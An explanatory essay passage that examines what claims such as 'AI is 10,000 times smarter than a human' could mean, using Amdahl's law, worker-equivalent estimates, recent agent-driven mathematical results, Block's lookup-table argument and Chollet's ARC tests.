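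A system's *time horizon*, METR's best-known measure, is the length of the tasks it can complete in 50% of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labor the system can replace at that success rate. It can also be mistaken for a measure of speed, but a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the system works for four hours.

| Task | Machine's speed ÷ person's speed |
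|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers of up to ten digits | 10 billion or more |
| Reading a book | 400 or more |
| Writing text, fastest services of 2026 | about 300 to 400 |
| Writing text, early 2024 | about 20 |
| Completing a software task | several |

How much faster a machine is than a human depends heavily on the task, so "10,000 times faster than a human" is incomplete unless the task is specified. In arithmetic, machines passed that mark in 1945. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could multiply two ten-digit numbers in about three thousandths of a second. A person who took one minute to do it with a pencil would be about 20,000 times slower.

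A fair comparison of speed also has to hold quality fixed. One example from the discussion of Erdil's post is chess in 1997. Programs on ordinary computers could produce a bad move almost instantly, but to match the best human players they needed far more time to think than the players had.

### A published figure of 50 times

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses that once AI can do all of an AI company's research, it will work at 50 times human speed. He multiplies 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for variable use of compute, such as letting a cheaper and faster model do some of the work. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50 for simplicity and because he worries that he is overestimating.

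Only the factor of 5 is clearly serial speed. The 3 measures hours of work. A week has 168 hours, so it compares a machine that never stops with a person who works 56 hours a week. Against a 40-hour week it would be 4.2. The machine gets more done in a week, but it doesn't think any faster in a given hour. Coordination only helps groups, not a researcher working alone. The 2 for variable compute is harder to classify. If the system does routine steps faster and just as well, its chain of thought finishes sooner, and its serial speed is 10 times a person's. If the model that uses less compute makes more mistakes, part of that speed comes from doing lower-quality work.

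Errors in the factors compound because the factors are multiplied together. The product would be 14 rather than 60 if every factor were 30% lower, and 171 if every factor were 30% higher. Greenblatt also multiplies his 50 by the number of copies, but that gives an amount of work, not a speed.

Even with much more compute, his figure stays far below 10,000. In the trade-off he sketches, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes each copy only 1.25 times as fast, because most of the gain goes into more and better copies. Ten thousand times the effective compute would then multiply speed by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, and raise his figure from 50 to about 122. Developers who cared mainly about speed could choose a different trade-off.

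### Amdahl's law

How much a faster mind speeds up a project depends on how much of the project is thinking. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. That is nearly right, but web pages wouldn't load any faster. Suppose a search normally takes 60 seconds, including three seconds of waiting for pages to load. At ten times the speed, the other 57 seconds shrink to 5.7, so the whole search takes 8.7 seconds and is 6.9 times as fast. At 10,000 times the speed, the search still takes just over three seconds, which is only about 20 times as fast.

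The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers that divide their work among many processors. Suppose a job takes time *T*, and a share *p* of that time goes to work that can run *s* times faster. The rest of the job takes as long as before, so

new time = (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*.

Dividing the old time *T* by the new time gives **Amdahl's law**:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

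As *s* grows, the term *p*/*s* shrinks toward zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*) but never reaches it.

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, so that *p* is 0.9. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about eight hours. The experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about 10 times faster, and even an infinitely fast thinker couldn't finish it in less than a year.

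| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thought is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thought is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 48 | 909 |
| 99.99% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 50 | 10,000 |

If a project is 90% thinking, making thought 50 times faster, Greenblatt's figure, speeds up the whole project 8.5 times. Making it 10,000 times faster, Son's figure, raises that only to 10 times. The larger figure matters only when almost nothing in the project has to wait for the outside world. A proof in pure mathematics may come close to that, but developing a new drug doesn't.

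### Experiments as the bottleneck

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, has used this kind of reasoning against forecasts of very rapid progress. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's next chapter, reports his view that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because progress will soon have to wait for slower processes. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the researchers think. Wang's own post about superintelligence listed "experimentation" among the remaining obstacles.

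If everyone at an AI company thought ten times more slowly, the company would surely make much slower progress. According to Amdahl's law, thinking ten times faster would also make a difference, but by a smaller factor. With *p* at 90%, thinking ten times more slowly makes a project take 9.1 times as long, while thinking ten times faster makes it 5.3 times as fast. The benefit of further speedups shrinks gradually rather than running out at human speed. It has probably already shrunk somewhat for AI researchers, since they often complain that they don't have enough computers for their experiments.

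A better reply to Kelly is that fast thinkers would choose fewer and better experiments. Amdahl's law treats the time that experiments take as fixed, but much of it goes on experiments that more careful planning would have made unnecessary. If planning divides that time by *q*, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*)/*q* + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 90%, *s* at 10,000 and *q* at 5, the project goes about 50 times faster rather than 10 times faster. Such a thinker could put another hundred years of thought into planning and add less than four days to the project.

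Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed, but only up to a point. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 explanations is true, and that each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer and takes a month. Testing the explanations one at a time could take 999 experiments. If every experiment can instead rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, the work takes ten months no matter how fast the experimenter thinks.

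In many fields, nobody knows how to design experiments that divide the possibilities so neatly. A fast thinker has much more time to look for them, but if speed is its only advantage, it will find only those it would eventually have found at normal speed.

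## Running more copies

### Counting a machine in workers

A company can get more work out of a model by running more copies of it, without making the model run faster. This raises *throughput*, the total work that all the copies do per unit of time. People often express throughput in *worker-equivalents*. A system that does as much work in a day as 500 people would has a throughput of 500 worker-equivalents.

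On this reading, "10,000 times smarter than a human" compares a machine with a population of 10,000 humans. The ratio is meaningful because work done per day has a true zero. But any company with 10,000 employees would then also be 10,000 times smarter than a human, and people don't describe companies that way.

The calculation has two steps:

number of copies = compute available ÷ compute one copy needs

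worker-equivalents = number of copies × speed of each copy,

where compute is in operations per second and a speed of 1 is a person's. Suppose a data center can devote 10¹⁹ operations per second to inference and one copy needs 10¹³. The data center can then run a million copies. If each works at 10 times human speed, they amount to 10 million worker-equivalents.

The total doesn't show how much of it comes from speed. Ten million copies at human speed would also make 10 million worker-equivalents, but they couldn't finish a long chain of thought any sooner than a person. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt multiplies his 50-fold speed by a guess of 20,000 copies to get a million worker-equivalents. He points out that this workforce, unlike a million people, can in effect merge 50 workers into one who thinks 50 times faster.

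In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave such a workforce its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so every million copies would equal 10 million to 100 million worker-equivalents. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also by Amodei, asks readers to imagine 50 million people, which fits that range. He also requires each copy to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and he sensibly treats this as a ranking rather than a number to multiply.

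### How many workers existing chips could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate started from the number of tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. A token probably took 100 billion to 600 billion operations, which suggested between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied roughly 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added 25% for other uses, which came to 20 trillion. Its final estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

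The harder step is deciding how many tokens make a day's work. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million to do a person's eight-hour day of work. Epoch AI combined these two approaches to reach its estimate of 7 million. It also divided OpenAI's compute by a brain's, which gave a much smaller number.

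| What counts as one worker's day | Amount | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for the same software work | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A brain's computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 116,000 |

The chips are the same in every row, but the largest number of workers is nearly 700 times the smallest. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million workers for the entire world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. One reason its estimate is lower is that it allots each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, or 2.9 million per working day, which is 12 times the amount in the table's first row.

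Any such estimate also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If nothing else had changed, the number of workers would have more than quadrupled without any copy becoming smarter.

The bottom of Epoch AI's range is 40 times Son's figure, so if "10,000 times smarter than a human" means 10,000 worker-equivalents, OpenAI's systems had passed that mark by 2025. But the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so Epoch AI warned that the systems couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees. Many ordinary jobs include other tasks, and running more copies of a model doesn't help if it can't do a task at all.

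### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 *agents*, roughly Son's number, to work on a single problem. Agents are copies of a model that can use tools and work through many steps on their own. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that credit is in dispute because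 OpenAI began after hearing rumors that turned out to concern related work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work before they released it.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours each work a total of 880,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so if each agent worked at human pace, the group did about 440 years of full-time work.

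That figure may be too high, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem from others partway through, or too low, because the agents probably worked faster than people. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. At 240,000 tokens a day and 250 working days a year, that would be about 2,200 years of human thought. If the agents needed as many tokens to do an hour of human work as GPT-5 did on software tasks, the total would be between 65 and 650 years.

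None of these totals is large compared with the effort people had already made. Five mathematicians working full time since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalized sense, would have put in about 460 years, and the profession has surely spent far more. So 440 years of ordinary mathematical work probably wouldn't have been enough to solve the problem. Either the agents were better at this problem than most mathematicians, or they had a better starting point.

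The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them other people's ideas to build on. Most experts had left the outside force out of the equations because they expected it to make no difference. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that including it might make the equations break down. OpenAI's proof uses such a force.

A smaller result from the same week is better evidence of an individual agent's ability. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years, for a problem that mathematicians had also failed to solve for a long time. It is hard to explain that by the number of agents alone. But to know how much of the Navier–Stokes result came from skill and how much from the number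 of agents, we would need to know how 10,000 copies of an older model, or 1,000 copies of the new one, would have done.

If we measure intelligence by population, the group of 10,000 agents was 10,000 times smarter than any of its members. By the same measure, a group of 20,000 would have been 20,000 times smarter, even if it had finished the proof only an hour sooner.

### Why output grows more slowly than headcount

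Members of a large group sometimes repeat each other's work. *MACC* (2026), a paper on organizing AI agents for science, points out that researchers who don't share results repeatedly test the same hypotheses, and that large numbers of agents can do the same. Suppose a problem has 10,000 promising approaches and each of 10,000 agents picks one at random. On average, they will try only about 6,300, because many agents will pick the same ones. Copies of one model may do worse, since they are likely to favor the same ideas. If all 10,000 copies pick from the same 100 approaches, the other 9,900 will go untried. OpenAI reduced this risk by giving groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to take different approaches.

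Sharing results takes time as well. A group of *N* members contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and about 50 million for 10,000 agents. In 1975, the software engineer Fred Brooks used this growth in the number of pairs to explain why adding people to a late project can make it later. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about three per agent per hour. They therefore spent little time communicating, but an agent could easily miss what another had found, so OpenAI used a separate tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

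Other work can't be split at all. *Superintelligence 5* observes that ten people looking for the same fact on the internet would find it only a bit faster than one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, using the number of agents in place of the speed-up of thought. Steps that have to happen in sequence then limit the gain from extra copies, just as experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. The paper also mentions that agents can avoid this limit by working on more problems instead of trying to finish one sooner. For example, ten thousand copies can answer nearly 10,000 times as many routine customer questions as one copy.

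Economists often summarize all these losses in one formula:

output ∝ *N*^λ,

where *N* is the number of workers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice the workers produce twice the output. Below 1, each doubling multiplies output by less than two. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the loss from researchers working in parallel the "stepping on toes effect".

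| λ | Output of 10,000 copies, compared with one | Copies needed for 10,000 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | about 215,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 million |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for the effect of more researchers on the rate of technological progress. With that value, 10,000 copies would make progress 1,000 times as fast as one copy. The true figure for such a large group could well be lower because, as the paper suggests, a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first and leave the ones that are harder to divide.

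Better organization could make additional copies more useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the methods for dividing, coordinating and combining work as a technology that can improve, and gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. The author thinks shortages of researchers and equipment have usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Automation could reverse that if the number of researchers grows faster than the methods for organizing them improve.

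A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* went further and argued that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. By the commenter's count, the yearly number of significant advances in four lists stayed about the same from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew a thousandfold or more. That would put λ near zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries, and doubted that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. The replies seem right. Lists of the greatest advances also tend to include about the same number from every period, however much was discovered.

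More copies help most when each copy can do most of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do, and assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another. If AI supplies 10,000 times as much labor as the human researchers, research effort rises about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 315-fold when it can do nine-tenths. These figures use the paper's formula and its preferred setting for how well tasks substitute for each other.

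Amodei expects large losses of this kind even from his country of geniuses, which has millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and at least ten times as fast as a person. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that it would speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them at the same time. But he is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some discoveries need earlier ones.

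### "Smarter than all humans combined"

Son's comparison of AGI with "the total intelligence of humankind" makes sense only if it uses a quantity that can be added up, such as hours of work. Eight billion people are about 1,100 times Epoch AI's 7 million workers. If the number of workers quadrupled every year, roughly as OpenAI's computing power did in 2024 and 2025, it would pass eight billion in about five years and reach 80 trillion, which is 10,000 times humankind, in nearly 12. Few people would expect such growth to last that long.

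Hours of work add up like volumes of water, but skill behaves more like temperature. If you pour two glasses of water at 20 degrees into a jug, the jug holds twice as much water as one glass, still at 20 degrees. Similarly, two equally good chess players don't make one player who is twice as good. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves.

"All humans combined" could instead refer to everything that at least one person can do. A system would then be smarter than humankind if it could match the best surgeon at surgery, the best poet at poetry and so on through every skill. This standard is demanding and clear, but it only compares two lists of abilities. Even if a system could do everything on the human list and more, that wouldn't make it ten times smarter, because the comparison doesn't produce a ratio.

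The phrase might also mean what people achieve by working together, which depends on their intelligence but also on libraries, laboratories, markets and several thousand years of earlier work. Saying that humankind achieves eight billion times as much as one person assumes that λ is exactly 1. If diminishing returns made λ 0.75 instead, eight billion people would achieve only about 27 million times as much as one person. Nobody has measured λ for humankind, and most people work on separate tasks rather than one shared project, so the true factor could be very different.

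### Twice the pace of progress

There is better evidence for a much smaller multiple. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

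The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

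Doubling the pace of AI progress may have taken far more than twice the labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the increase in labor from the doubled pace. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that labor increased about tenfold.

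Ten times the labor, in this sense, differs from ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people. With a λ of 0.75, Anthropic would have needed about 22 times the staff.

Progress can be twice as fast even if "twice as smart" has no meaning. METR's published estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Suppose a company's models used to gain 5 points a year on such an index and now gain 10. If the index is an interval scale, the new pace is twice the old one wherever its zero lies. But a model that goes from 150 points to 160 in that year hasn't become twice as smart. The factor of two describes how quickly Anthropic replaces its models with better ones, and it doesn't depend on how capable those models are.

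## Why storing data is not intelligence

AI systems have also processed far more text than any person has. An adult who reads 240 words per minute for two hours a day gets through about 630 million words in 60 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 11 trillion words, more than ten thousand times as many. This ratio is meaningful because amounts of text have a true zero.

Comparing how much text a machine and a person store doesn't show how much smarter the machine is. At six characters per word, 6.3 trillion words take up about 38 terabytes. Two large hard disks can hold that much, and nobody thinks the disks are smarter than a person. Copying the text onto two more disks would double the amount stored without adding any facts.

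### Storing, retrieving and working out

Suppose someone wants to know which day of the week March 14, 2187 will be, and tries a library catalogue, a search engine and a solver. The catalogue stores descriptions of books, so it can list books about calendars and their shelf numbers, but the reader still has to find or work out the answer. The search engine can retrieve the answer, which is Wednesday, if anyone has published a calendar for 2187. Otherwise it can only return other pages about calendars. The solver is a short program that contains the leap-year rules and the weekday of one known date, so it can work out the answer even if nobody has written it down.

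A table giving the weekday of every date in 10,000 years would have 3,652,425 entries. But a year can start on any of seven weekdays and either is or isn't a leap year, so only 14 yearly calendars are possible. Someone who noticed this could replace the table with those 14 calendars and a rule for choosing among them. These would give the same answers, and the rule would also work for the year after the table ends.

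Within those 10,000 years, the table and the rule give identical answers. If we can judge a machine only by its answers, a big enough table could pass for intelligent.

### Block's lookup table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. In the *Turing test*, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. On one popular reading, any system that can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tried to refute this view with an imaginary machine. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being smarter than somebody else. His argument has five premises:

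1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything one party types is sensible. A large enough team could in principle list them all, perhaps by imagining how one particular aunt would reply.
3. A simple machine could use the list to hold a conversation. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues in this way.
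4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge types.
5. The machine is not intelligent. It "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces its replies.

The fifth premise is the most open to doubt, because Block may just be giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He responds with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until people discover the method. They then stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's ability, without changing what they mean by "ability". This seems right, and teachers take the same view of a student who copies a perfect exam.

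A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behavior, not in its internal processes. For example, a judge could ask about this morning's news, which a list finished last year wouldn't cover. But Block had considered a similar question and pointed out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. The list could also include sensible replies for when the judge tells the machine the news.

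A more practical problem is the size of the list. Take a conversation of 1,000 characters, about half a page, written with only 26 letters and the space. The number of possible strings is

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹,

while the observable universe holds some 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one entry per atom, the table would run out of atoms once conversations were longer than 55 characters, or about ten words.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but even without them there are too many to store. If English carries about one bit per character, there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible strings of that length. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each. He doesn't consider the size a problem, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a single counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build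 it.

### Compactness and speed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is most interested in the table's size. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) distinguishes *exponential* growth, in which each extra character multiplies the resources needed, from *polynomial* growth, in which the resources rise with a fixed power of the conversation's length. If a program's running time grows with the square of that length, doubling the length quadruples the number of steps. In the table, however, the same doubling squares the number of entries, from 10¹⁴³¹ to about 10²⁸⁶³.

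Aaronson uses this distinction to set out several critics' reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. The critics agreed that a giant table wouldn't understand its answers, but they dismissed such a table as a fiction. To explain how a program small and fast enough to exist could answer so much, they argued, we would have to suppose that it contained abstract concepts and some ability to learn and reason. On this view, a system that understands differs from a table in how compactly and quickly it produces its answers. Aaronson calls the idea "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to say whether it is true.

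Block had already discussed a similar proposal, inspired by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to prevent searches from growing exponentially. He replied that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his main point, because the condition concerns how a system works internally. He also thought it was hard to state properly. If a system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since the brain's methods may only postpone it, but if a long enough delay is sufficient, a cleverly shortened table might qualify too.

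Block is right that an unintelligent machine with perfect replies isn't a contradiction. But the critics' reply is more useful for judging machines that exist. A model with a trillion adjustable values is far too small to store 10³⁰¹ conversations, so it can't be looking up its replies in a list of complete conversations. It might still be retrieving shorter pieces and joining them.

Compactness doesn't measure how many times smarter something is either. The 14 yearly calendars contain 5,117 dates, so the table covering 10,000 years is about 714 times as large. A table covering 140,000 years would be about 10,000 times as large, but replacing it with the 14 calendars would take the same insight.

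### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Psychologists, following Raymond Cattell, distinguish *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and practiced skill a person has built up, from *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve problems unlike any the person has met before. Vocabulary tests mostly measure the first, and puzzles with unfamiliar patterns of shapes mostly measure the second. Fluid intelligence usually starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into a person's sixties, which is good evidence that the two abilities are distinct. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) roughly matches crystallized intelligence to retrieving information and fluid intelligence to transforming it, and builds a test for AI from these two operations.

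Cattell's distinction helps explain why people confuse stored knowledge with intelligence. People infer the meanings of most words they know from context rather than being taught them, so someone with a large vocabulary has probably been good at inferring things from limited evidence. A model with the same vocabulary may have seen each word in thousands of sentences. Its score on a vocabulary test shows that it knows the words, but is much weaker evidence than a person's score that it learns quickly.

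### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, the definition is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)],

where the difficulty of generalizing depends on how far the task departs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. The first is more intelligent by this definition. Knowledge and experience are in the denominator, so a system that needs 10,000 times as much text as a person to reach the same skill comes out as less intelligent, not more.

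Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI around this idea. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The games require almost no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

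AI systems did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next.

| Test | Earlier score | Best score by December 2026 |
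|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, annual competition | 24% (2025) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.43% (spring 2026) | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved between moves | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% |

*Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system was tested offline on hidden puzzles, so it couldn't look up the answers.

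ARC-AGI-3 also comes close to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it counts the actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its testers had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

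The number of actions has a true zero, so "twice as efficient" makes sense for the games. "Ten thousand times as efficient" doesn't, because the machine would have to finish a level that takes a person 100 actions in a hundredth of an action. The ratio also leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, which Chollet's definition would include. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

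A model's score can rise greatly without any change in the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Remembering what it had already tried clearly helped, but it would be strange to call the model three times smarter because of two settings.

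Small systems can solve many of the grid puzzles with very little stored information. ARC Prize gave its 2025 award for best paper to a model with about 7 million adjustable values, which solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, about 58,000 times as many. Another prizewinner solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 without training on outside data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports a score of 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no neural network, by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. None of these small systems can hold a conversation, but they all solve puzzles they have never seen.

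### Do language models only retrieve?

Skeptics say that language models mainly retrieve what they have read. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen the answer to a question that looks new to the person asking it, or to a very similar question. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their knowledge covered. The very low ARC-AGI-3 scores that spring fit this view well, since the same models did well on exams that reward knowledge. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

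The SuperARC test asks models for the rule behind a sequence. Hernández-Orallo reports that they mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence", which is a lookup table rather than a rule. This finding is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the sequences were strings of zeros and ones, chosen to keep cultural knowledge out of the test, and Hernández-Orallo considers this setting too narrow.

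The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* questions the later rise in ARC scores, arguing that laboratories now tune their systems to the tests' particular logic. They probably do, and practice on similar puzzles would make any score less impressive. But tuning can't fully explain the rise, because the hidden puzzles and games have their own rules, which the system still has to discover.

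*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents try a few actions in a game to test a guess about the rules. They write the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files and consult them later, so they retrieve only information they have already worked out for themselves. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, even though Frieder did not train the model on the test games and the system ran without internet access.

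The size of the models also makes pure retrieval unlikely. The 11 trillion words behind Llama 3.1 take up about 66 terabytes, while the largest version of the model takes up about 0.8 terabytes, roughly 80 times less. Ordinary file compression makes English text only a few times smaller. The model can reproduce some passages that occur often in its training data, but it can't contain all the text it was trained on, so it has to rely on patterns that apply to many sentences, much as the 14 calendars apply to any number of years.

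The best evidence against pure retrieval is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude had no finished proof to retrieve. A language model can produce text that only resembles a proof, but Lean verified this one.

Blind search can't explain the result either. Aaronson discusses a machine that looks for proofs by trying all 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary symbols. At *n* = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the machine finished. The Riemann proof is far longer than 1,000 symbols. Its first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines. To find a proof that long, Alpöge and Claude must have ruled out nearly all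 the possibilities without trying them.

It is harder to say how much credit Claude deserves, because Alpöge guided the approach. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If so, Claude was doing more than retrieving references for a mathematician who had already solved the problem.

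Much of Claude's proof may recombine methods that other mathematicians had published, and a skeptic could call that retrieval. But mathematicians also spend much of their time combining known methods, and there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to have stored them all. If combining old methods into a new proof counts as retrieval, then so does most human thinking, and the word no longer distinguishes machines from people.

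A narrower doubt is whether AI can invent new methods. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the year's results in mathematics show what AI can do with open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The team is preparing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

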